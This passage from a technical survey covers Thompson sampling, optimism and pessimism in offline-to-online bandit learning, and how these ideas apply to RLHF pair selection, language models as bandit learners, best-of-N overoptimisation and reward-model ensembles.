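plus a term that shrinks as T grows. Here C(π) measures how well the records cover π, and d measures how many different value estimates and policies the learner considers. The value of λ that gives this rate grows like √K, while each posterior variance shrinks in proportion to the arm's number of records, so the penalty fades as data accumulate. The guarantee also allows an adaptive logging policy.

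This guarantee is stronger than Uehara and Sun's because it doesn't assume that the environment was drawn from the learner's prior. But it averages over the learner's random draws, including the final choice among the T policies, so it doesn't rule out an unlucky result. The algorithm must also sample from a posterior whose normalising term is hard to compute, so large models would need an approximation.

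### Lower bounds from posterior samples

Draws can also give a lower bound. With 1,000 draws for each arm, the 50th smallest estimates the 5% quantile, and the learner picks the arm for which this value is highest. In a problem with many steps, the learner can run a policy in each sampled model and take a low quantile of the results.

A version that needs less computation uses the lowest of a few posterior draws for each arm. On average, 1/(n + 1) of the posterior lies below the lowest of n draws, so the lowest of 19 is close to the 5% quantile. With one draw for each of the original arms A and B, B's draw is higher 20.3% of the time. With the lowest of two draws for each, B's is higher about 6% of the time. With the lowest of ten, B's is almost never higher, because it averages 0.27 and A's averages about 0.84.

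Like other posterior quantiles, these bounds are only as reliable as the prior and the reward model. Conditional value at risk is another common choice. It is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the lowest 5% of draws.

### PSPO

Such caution can keep a learner from using its models' correct predictions about actions missing from the records. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose PSPO, a method that does not penalise uncertainty. The learner trains several models of the environment and draws one at random for each step of a simulated run.

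The learner weights each model in proportion to its prior weight times exp(−β · F), where β is a tuning parameter and F is the average squared difference between the learner's current value estimates and the values that the model implies. This isn't ordinary Bayesian updating, because although the learner trains the models on the records, a model then gains weight by agreeing with the learner's estimates. If those estimates are wrong where data are scarce, the weights could reinforce the mistake.

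PSPO also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy μ. For value estimates Q, the best policy gives action a a probability proportional to

μ(a) · exp(Q(a)/α),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference is the logging policy, and the records contain 100 trials of A and nine successful trials of B. With α = 0.1 and posterior means as the values, the policy chooses B only about 10% of the time, although B has the higher posterior mean. Lin and colleagues call their approach "pessimism-free", but this penalty can be conservative too.

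Lin and colleagues give conditions under which the weights, value estimates and policy converge together. Their theory doesn't guarantee that each full cycle improves the policy, because the estimated return can fall when the weights change. In tests on deterministic and random environments, they report better results than the leading methods. They also found that each main component of PSPO was necessary, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from posterior sampling alone.

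### When live trials follow

Suppose that a company uses its old records to choose a first policy and then keeps learning from new results. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that Thompson sampling suits this mixed setting as well as the purely online and purely offline ones. For a problem with one step, and apart from a small error term, they prove two bounds on the expected loss in a round:

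loss ≤ Γ · √(information from a trial of the chosen arm), for Thompson sampling and UCB

loss ≤ Γ · √(information from a trial of the best arm), for Thompson sampling and LCB.

The information is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the unknown parameters. Γ, which is defined differently from the information ratio in the earlier section, converts this information into the width of a confidence interval.

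The bound for the chosen arm limits regret over a long run, as in Russo and Van Roy's information argument. The bound for the best arm limits the loss in the first live round, because a trial of a well-recorded arm gives little new information. For Thompson sampling, the right-hand sides of the two bounds are equal because the chosen arm and the best arm have the same distribution.

How small the first loss must be depends on what Hu and colleagues call Bayesian coverage. For unrelated arms, if ρᵢ is arm i's share of the records, it is

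C = Σᵢ P(arm i is best | data) / ρᵢ.

A low value is good. For arms A and B, A has 100 of the 101 records, so

C = 0.797 / 0.990 + 0.203 / 0.0099 = 21.3.

Nearly all of this comes from B because it has just one record, even though its probability of being best is only 20.3%. With equal numbers of records, C would be 2.

For N records and T live rounds, the bound on Bayesian regret is proportional to

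√(N/C + T) − √(N/C).

The 101 records of A and B therefore count as only about five well-placed ones. Without the constant factor, the expression is 0.22 for one live round and 8.1 for 100 rounds. The corresponding values would be 0.07 and 5.2 if the records were evenly divided, and 1 and 10 with no records. These figures show only how the bound scales, because the theorem holds only for large N or T and treats the posterior used for C as fixed during the live trials.

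The theorem therefore allows a poor first choice. Thompson sampling takes B in the first live round about one time in five, although A has the higher expected reward. The guarantee is weak because a barely tested arm may be the best one. Because it sometimes takes B, Thompson sampling will eventually detect whether B is better, whereas a learner that always takes A has the same expected loss every round.

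Hu and colleagues also show how the other two rules, LCB and UCB, can fail. Suppose a logging policy chose one arm in an average of 499 out of 500 rounds, and that arm always pays 0.04. The other arm pays 0.16 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average is higher, at 0.08. There is about an 18% chance that the records contain exactly one trial of the second arm and that it paid nothing. LCB then never tries that arm and loses an average of 0.04 per round for ever. UCB has the opposite problem if the rare arm is worse but its only recorded trial went well.

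### Evidence for Thompson sampling in the mixed setting

Hu and colleagues simulated ten success/failure arms with 1,000 logged records followed by 100,000 live rounds. Thompson sampling did about as well as LCB early on and about as well as UCB in the long run. Rules that switched from LCB to UCB on a fixed schedule had a sudden rise in regret when they began using UCB. But the logging policy chose all arms equally often, so each had about 100 records. The simulation therefore didn't test the case where Thompson sampling is most likely to start badly, which is when a plausible best arm has hardly any records.

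For robot control and navigation, Hu and colleagues developed BOORL, which keeps some pessimism. It uses an existing pessimistic method to train five policies, each on a random subset of about 90% of the records. At each step in live use, it picks one of the five with a probability that rises exponentially with the policy's estimated value. Hu and colleagues train the policies pessimistically because, they argue, plain posterior sampling on offline data has no worst-case guarantee and can perform poorly.

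The tests of BOORL covered 21 datasets, with a million offline training steps and 200,000 live steps. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, its total improvement during the live phase was 698 points, compared with 392 for the next-best method that also continued from an offline policy. BOORL also finished ahead on 14 of the 21 datasets against RLPD, which started from an untrained policy but used the logged data while learning live. Each result averages five runs. These tests support using several policies after offline training, but they are weaker evidence about Thompson sampling itself, because BOORL starts from pessimistic policies and does not draw from an exact posterior.

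### A budget for exploration

A learner can also combine LCB and UCB explicitly. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* measures two kinds of regret over T live rounds. One compares the learner with the best arm, as usual. The other compares it with the logging policy, whose expected reward per round is

μ₀ = Σᵢ mᵢ · μᵢ / m,

where mᵢ of the m records come from arm i. This second regret is negative if the learner improves on the old policy.

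LCB is the safer rule for a short run with uneven records. Its loss per round relative to the logging policy is, with high probability, at most

β = √(2 · ln(K/δ)) · Σᵢ √mᵢ / m,

where δ sets the confidence level. UCB may spend the whole of a short run on arms with few records. But over a long run, UCB's worst-case regret relative to the best arm grows only like √(K · T), up to logarithms, while LCB's can grow in proportion to T. If all arms have the same number of records, UCB has the better guarantees at any length.

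The paper's algorithm, OTO, takes UCB's choice when it can afford to and LCB's choice otherwise. Its benchmark is LCB's initial lower bound minus a margin α · β. In each round, OTO computes a budget from three parts:

1. the amount by which its earlier UCB choices are sure to have beaten the benchmark, which is negative if they may have fallen short
2. the same amount for the choice that UCB would make now
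3. a credit of α · β for every round in which it followed LCB and for every round still to come.

OTO follows UCB if the total is positive. Suppose LCB's arm has a lower bound of 0.70 and the margin is 0.02, so the benchmark is 0.68. UCB picks an arm whose lower bound stays at 0. OTO can try that arm five times in a run of 200 rounds and 57 times in a run of 2,000. Because it counts the credit for later rounds in advance, it explores at the start of the run rather than the end. If the number of rounds is unknown, OTO first assumes two and doubles that number each time the run continues past it, which leads to repeated short bursts of exploration.

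When the number of rounds is known, OTO loses at most (1 + α) · β per round relative to the logging policy, with high probability. Its regret relative to the best arm exceeds UCB's bound by at most a term proportional to K · ln(K/δ) / (α · β). A larger α makes OTO behave more like UCB, and α = 0 turns it into LCB.

The simulations used 20 success/failure arms and 2,000 records, 200 for each of the first ten arms and none for the other ten. The first ten arms all succeeded half the time. The other ten succeeded a quarter of the time, except in one version where one of them succeeded three-quarters of the time. Each case had 200 runs, with α = 0.2 and a known number of rounds.

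| Untested arms | Live rounds | Better of LCB and UCB | OTO's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worse | 200 | LCB | UCB at first, then LCB |
| All worse | 2,000 | LCB | UCB at first, then LCB |
| One is the best arm | 200 | LCB | UCB at first, then LCB |
| One is the best arm | 2,000 | UCB | UCB throughout |

OTO's regret was between that of the other two in the cases where it switched, and it matched UCB's in the last case. These results are more informative than the guarantee, because for 200 rounds the guarantee allows a loss of 0.44 per round relative to the logging policy, and no arm in these problems is more than 0.25 worse than that policy.

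A second experiment used real advertising records from the company Avazu. The arms were seven models for predicting clicks, and the records came from a simulated deployment of one of them, the old model. In runs of 3,000 rounds, LCB got more clicks than UCB. In runs of 300,000, UCB did better if one of the newer models was the best, and LCB's lead shrank if the old model was the best. With moderate values of α, OTO came close to the better rule in every case. Picking the model with the lowest prediction error on held-out records did worse than all three, because the old model had chosen which advertisements appeared in those records. The comparison did not include Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show whether an explicit budget works better than random draws.

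### When the old rewards no longer apply

All these methods assume that the live arms have the same means as the recorded ones. This assumption fails if, for example, the records come from last year's customers or from an imperfect simulator. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier proofs show no method can beat purely online learning on every problem without prior knowledge of a limit on the change in means. The paper assumes that the learner knows, for each arm, a bound Vᵢ on how much the arm's recorded and live means differ.

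Cheung and Lyu found a simple solution for upper-bound rules in 2024. Their rule, MINUCB, computes one upper bound from live results alone and another from all the data, with an extra allowance for the possible change, then uses the smaller. Suppose the live results have an average of 0.50 and a statistical allowance of 0.30, for a bound of 0.80. All the data have an average of 0.55, a statistical allowance of 0.05 and a change allowance of 0.10, for a bound of 0.70. Both bounds are probably above the arm's true live mean, so the smaller one is too, and the learner uses 0.70. If the change allowance were 0.40, the second bound would be 1.00, so the learner would use 0.80 and ignore the records.

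Posterior draws don't allow this, because a draw is as likely to be too low as too high. If two independent draws for the best arm are centred on its true mean, the smaller one falls below that mean 75% of the time. Taking the larger draw would overestimate inferior arms just as often.

Anchor-TS, the method of Li and colleagues, uses a median instead. In each round, the learner computes three numbers for every arm:

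1. the average of the arm's live rewards
2. a draw from a normal distribution centred on that average, with a variance of about 1/n after n live trials
3. a draw from a narrower normal distribution, centred on the average of all the arm's data plus a shift.

For each arm, the algorithm computes an index, the median of the arm's two draws and its live average. It chooses the arm with the highest index and updates that arm's data. If both draws are on the same side of the live average, the index is the draw nearer to it; otherwise, the index is the live average. For example, if misleading records produce a draw of 0.70 for an arm with a live average of 0.50 and a live draw of 0.55, the arm's index is only 0.55.

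The shift is Vᵢ times the share of the arm's data that comes from the records, which is enough to offset the largest possible underestimate. Without it, the best arm could go untried for a long time. If its live average started too low and its records were also too low, both draws would have to be unusually high for the learner to try it again. More records would narrow the second draw's distribution and make another try even less likely.

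For N⋆ records of the best arm and Nᵢ of each inferior arm i, Li and colleagues bound regret by a constant times the sum over inferior arms of

Δᵢ · [(C₁ · ln T/Δᵢ² − Nᵢ · (1 − 3ωᵢ/Δᵢ)₊)₊ + (C₂ · ln T/Δᵢ² − N⋆)₊ + C₃/Δᵢ²],

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants, and the subscript + means that a negative value counts as zero. The quantity ωᵢ is Vᵢ plus the amount by which the arm's recorded mean exceeds its live mean. If nothing has changed and Vᵢ is zero, every record reduces the number of live trials needed. If the records overstate an inferior arm's mean by 0.05, Vᵢ is also 0.05 and the gap is 0.3, then ωᵢ is 0.1 and that arm's records count for nothing.

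MINUCB's bound instead multiplies Nᵢ by (1 − ωᵢ/Δᵢ)², which is never smaller than the factor for Anchor-TS and would still count 44% of those records. Li and colleagues emphasise that Anchor-TS also benefits from records of the best arm, but those records reduce a term that MINUCB's bound doesn't contain. The bounds therefore give no reason to prefer Anchor-TS, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

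The basic simulation had ten arms with a live mean of 0.8 for the best and 0.5 for the others, Gaussian noise with variance 1, and 2,000 records. Each setting had 50 runs of 10,000 rounds. When the means had not changed and the records were evenly divided among the arms, UCB and Thompson sampling had no regret if they treated the records as live data. Anchor-TS had a little regret because it first needs some live results, but it had the lowest regret in the other settings where the means had not changed. When the gap was only 0.1 and most records came from the best arm, MINUCB did worse than a UCB rule that ignored the records, because the records lowered the best arm's upper bound and made MINUCB try the other arms more.

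Anchor-TS would keep part of its advantage without old data. An inferior arm needs two high draws to look good instead of one, so the learner tries it about half as often. This is safe for rewards between 0 and 1, because draws with variance 1/n explore much more than necessary. With Gaussian rewards of variance 1, the same draws don't explore more than necessary, and the Lai-Robbins bound implies that a rule that explores so little must do badly for some means. By Fan and Glynn's reasoning about rare losses, the chance of an extreme loss over T rounds could then be about 1/√T, or 1% for 10,000 rounds, and 50 runs could easily include no such loss.

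In the tests with changed means, the best arm's recorded mean was 0.5 and the others' was 0.6, so the records put the best arm last. Anchor-TS again had the lowest regret. But except in the tests that varied Vᵢ, the learner was given the exact size of each change, 0.3 for the best arm and 0.1 for the others. Adding these to the recorded means gives 0.8 and 0.7, which already puts the best arm first. The records helped less as Vᵢ grew, though Anchor-TS never did worse than Thompson sampling without them.

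## From 2023: optimism and pessimism in language models

Developers who train language models on people's preferences face both the online and the offline problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to these choices. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores. Reward models usually assume that raters prefer an answer with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability

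exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

so an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF projects collect their comparisons once and then train on that fixed dataset. A project that keeps asking raters can explore, and it has to decide which answers are worth a rater's time.

### Choosing which answers to show raters

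Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used Thompson sampling to choose the pairs. For each prompt, a small Google model called Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate answers. In place of a posterior, the learner had ten small neural networks, each of which turned Nano's internal representation of an answer into a score. The networks started from different random weights, and training penalised them for moving far from their starting points. They therefore tend to agree where there have been many comparisons and to disagree elsewhere. The method, called double Thompson sampling, has three steps:

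1. Pick one of the ten networks at random and take the answer that it scores highest.
2. Pick a network at random again and take its highest-scoring answer.
3. If the two answers are the same, repeat step 2. After 30 failed attempts, take a random second answer.

Apart from that last resort, raters see only answers that at least one network ranks first, so at most ten of the 100 candidates are eligible.

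Dwaracherla and colleagues measured progress by using the reward model to pick the best of 100 new answers and comparing that answer with an ordinary one from Nano. Random pairs needed 30,000 comparisons to reach a level that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. The best method without uncertainty estimates, which favoured answers with high scores, also needed far more comparisons than double Thompson sampling. Infomax, which chose the pair on which the networks' predictions differed most, did well early but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting answers that were uncertain but clearly not the best.

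*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless returned to a rule like infomax, with 100 networks and a larger language model that kept learning between batches of comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, its method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The result may differ from the earlier one because Nano never changed in that experiment, whereas here the candidates improved during training, so fewer questions concerned poor answers. The tenfold reduction in comparisons also comes partly from learning online and from a change to the training rule that stops performance from collapsing. The projected thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons is extrapolated from fitted curves.

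Thompson sampling can do worse than random choice when the comparisons train a language model directly. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and another model judge the answers. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the chosen pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They also trained a new reward model on the same pairs. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

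| How the pair was chosen | Language model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Highest draw and lowest draw | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest optimistic gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling usually picked two good answers, and the language model learned little from comparisons between them. Pairing the answer with the highest draw in one sample and the answer with the lowest draw in another gave much clearer contrasts. The last rule is optimistic about one answer and pessimistic about the other. It picks the pair with the largest difference between one answer's upper bound and the other's lower bound. As in the earlier conflict between low regret and a good final recommendation, the answers shown to raters don't have to be good if only the trained model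 matters.

This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because the reward model there had to find the best of 100 answers, which requires telling good answers apart. The training method matters too. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better when training used two alternatives to DPO, though only with large datasets.

Choosing pairs carefully may also not be worth the computation. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a rule that first selected prompts on which the language model's answers were unpredictable, then selected the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. The rule did not consistently outperform random selection, and it made each cycle of data collection take about 20 times as long. For one small model, random pairs sometimes led to a severe loss of general ability, which the rule avoided. The tests covered only models with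 up to seven billion parameters, and the rule did not use a posterior or an ensemble, so the results are weak evidence about Thompson sampling. All four studies used software in place of human raters.

### Language models as bandit learners

A language model can also be the learner, for example when it chooses which experiment to run next. Later work often builds on a 2024 test by Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in which a language model plays a bandit through text. One of the five arms succeeds 60% of the time, and each of the others succeeds 40% of the time. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on a worse arm if the prompt did not tell them to explore.

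*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) shows that the wording of the problem can matter more than the rewards. Three models chose among arms that paid 75, 50 and 25. In this version the rewards had no noise, so one trial of each arm was enough to find the best. The table shows regret as a share of the largest possible regret, averaged over ten runs.

| | Random letters and digits as labels | Worst arm labelled "Highest", best arm "Lowest" |
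|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Two of the three models did about as well as UCB1 when the arms had meaningless labels, but two of them spent most of the run on bad arms when the labels were misleading. Misleading labels act like a strong, wrong prior that nobody can inspect or reweight. The models explored considerably more when the rewards were negative, although subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which arm is best.

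Early commitment also appears when the arms are other language models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose one of two peers for each of 50 tasks. Over 30 runs, UCB mostly chose the better peer. The language models tended to use one peer for nearly the whole run, often the worse one. This pattern resembles the greedy learner's failure, and averages would hide it.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven real datasets from chemistry and biology. Each model chose 30 to 100 experiments in ten batches. On average, no language-model set-up beat the best statistical method for each dataset, though the language models did better on two datasets. They chose less uncertain candidates than even a greedy statistical rule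 did, and stayed close to candidates already tested.

The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but how strongly it emphasized exploration was unrelated to how unusual the chosen experiments were. Telling the models to explore made no difference. A tool that supplied a statistical model's uncertainty estimates closed about half of the gap to the uncertainty-seeking methods. When Akke and colleagues also removed past results from the prompt, leaving the tool as the language model's only source of information about them, its choices were about as uncertain as Thompson sampling's. This suggests that the list of past results partly caused the narrow search. But removing the list had no clear effect on performance, so more exploration was not always better.

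*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in search problems with tempting but mediocre solutions. In one, GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum reward with 36 queries, while a simple rule that chose branches at random, favouring those with high rewards so far, reached 94%. Dividing the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the models' results, although it can't help an optimal searcher. Each new run gives a model that commits too early another chance to start somewhere better. These tests predate the newest models, which may explore better.

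### Thompson sampling written in words

Instead of hoping that a language model will explore, a designer can have it carry out a known algorithm. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, divided Thompson sampling among three calls to a language model:

1. One writes a description of what the learner knows about each arm and how uncertain it is, and revises it after each result.
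2. Another reads this description and writes down one plausible set of success rates.
3. A third chooses the best arm under those rates.

For the five-armed test, the initial description stated a uniform Beta(1,1) prior for every arm, which led the model to keep counts of successes and failures. These counts determine the exact posterior, so the difficult part is drawing from it. The randomness of the draw depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. With arms A and B from the earlier table, a correct sampler ranks B first 20.3% of the time. A model that always writes down rates near the posterior means would never rank B first, even with perfect counts.

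In the experiments, GPT-4o at temperatures up to 1 often named the arm with the most successes as the best, which made the method nearly greedy. At 1.2, the method's average regret over 100 rounds was lower than that of ordinary Thompson sampling. However, this was the best of four settings over only 20 runs, and a slightly greedy learner can look good in a short run. There is not yet a rule for choosing the temperature that gives the right spread for a given set of counts.

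The method is more useful where no standard posterior exists. In a customer-service task, the learner had 20 attempts to find the cause of a problem, and GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities. The list sometimes omitted the true cause, and the method then had no way to add it. When Arumugam and Griffiths ensured the list included the true cause, without revealing which one it was, the method did far better than other language-model agents. A stronger model helped in a small problem with several steps, where GPT-4o failed to track the uncertainties but o1-mini matched conventional posterior sampling.

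### How the best of N answers can be the worst

Without new comparisons, the reward model's errors remain. Best-of-N selection samples N answers from a language model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. As with the optimiser's curse, the winner's score tends to be too high, and a larger N makes rare scoring errors more likely to determine the winner.

Suppose the true values of ordinary answers follow a standard normal distribution and the reward model scores these answers perfectly. One answer in a thousand triggers a flaw in the reward model and scores 10, although its true value is 0.

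| Number of answers | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flawed answer wins | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Average true value of the winner | 1.52 | 2.27 | 1.19 | 0.00 |

More answers help at first, because the best of 100 ordinary answers is better than the best of ten. Beyond a few hundred, flawed answers win so often that the average quality of the winning answers falls, even though their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

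A very large N also helps less than one might expect. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that, in a model where true rewards are normally distributed, even a perfect judge can't raise the average reward by more than √(2 · ln N) standard deviations. In the example, going from 100 to 10,000 answers would raise a perfect judge's average only from 2.5 to 3.9. The paper also proves that, in this model, selecting from N answers with a suitable penalty for uncertainty is strictly better than plain best-of-N.

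### Penalties from reward-model ensembles

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. If three of them give a flawed answer scores of 10, 9 and −3, the average is still high, at 5.3, but a learner that uses the lowest score would reject the answer. Using the lowest score is a moderate form of pessimism, like taking the lowest of three posterior draws. A second method subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average.

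*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested both penalties, using a separate "gold" reward model as the truth. Neither penalty led to overoptimisation in best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, but averaging the scores did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Training the language model on the penalised scores also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Such training can produce answers that the original model would almost never write, and the reward models have been trained on little similar data.

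### Limiting how far selection can go

A learner can also be pessimistic without estimating uncertainty for each answer by limiting how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. Rejection sampling does this by considering answers one at a time and accepting each with a probability that depends on its score.

In the example with flawed answers, suppose that this probability is proportional to the answer's weight, which is the amount by which its score exceeds 1, or zero if the score is lower. A flawed answer has a weight of 9. The accepted answer is then flawed 9.8% of the time and has an average true value of 1.72, however many answers are available. That average is lower than best-of-N's 2.27 with 100 answers but higher than its 1.19 with 1,000. If an answer with a weight of 9 is always accepted, the rule considers about 98 answers on average before accepting one.

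Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed an algorithm of this type, called InferenceTimePessimism. They proved that its performance is optimal and does not get worse as N grows. Best-of-N can also be optimal with the right N, but only under strict conditions on how well the language model's own answers cover the good ones, and when N is too large it provably selects answers that the reward model overrates. The language model corresponds to the logging policy in the LCB guarantee. If it almost never writes a good answer, careful selection cannot recover one. With InferenceTimePessimism, unlike best-of-N, a user who doesn't know the ideal N can safely generate more answers.

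### Does the spread track real error?

None of these methods uses an exact posterior over rewards. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes computing and sampling from one as intractable for nearly all reward models of this size. Like other approximate posteriors, the substitutes can be wrong in ways that more data won't correct, so it matters whether their spread is large where their errors are large.

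Dwaracherla and colleagues tested directly whether disagreement among their ten networks reflects real uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to raters preferring the first of two answers 90% of the time and 10% of the time. It predicts a 50% chance for a single rating, the same as a model that assigns all its probability to a 50% preference rate. But it gives two raters a 0.82 probability of agreeing, instead of 0.5. Predictions of several ratings together can therefore show whether the uncertainty is real. After 40,000 comparisons, the ten networks predicted single ratings about as well as one network did, but predicted ratings jointly much better. This is good evidence that their disagreement is informative, though the researchers had used the same measure to tune the learning rate. The test also didn't cover answers unlike those in the data, which selection exploits.

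The evidence for pessimistic ensembles is mostly indirect, in that penalising disagreement improved scores from the gold model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output layers on one shared reward model did about as well as three separate models, which reduces the compute needed for the penalty. This result could mean either that the shared version captures the useful disagreement or that both versions miss the same errors. For example, reward models trained on the same comparisons can all learn the raters' preference for long answers, in which case penalising disagreement won't catch a long, bad answer.

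Such a shared error does less harm while raters are still available, because Thompson sampling will show them the overrated answers and their choices can correct the scores.
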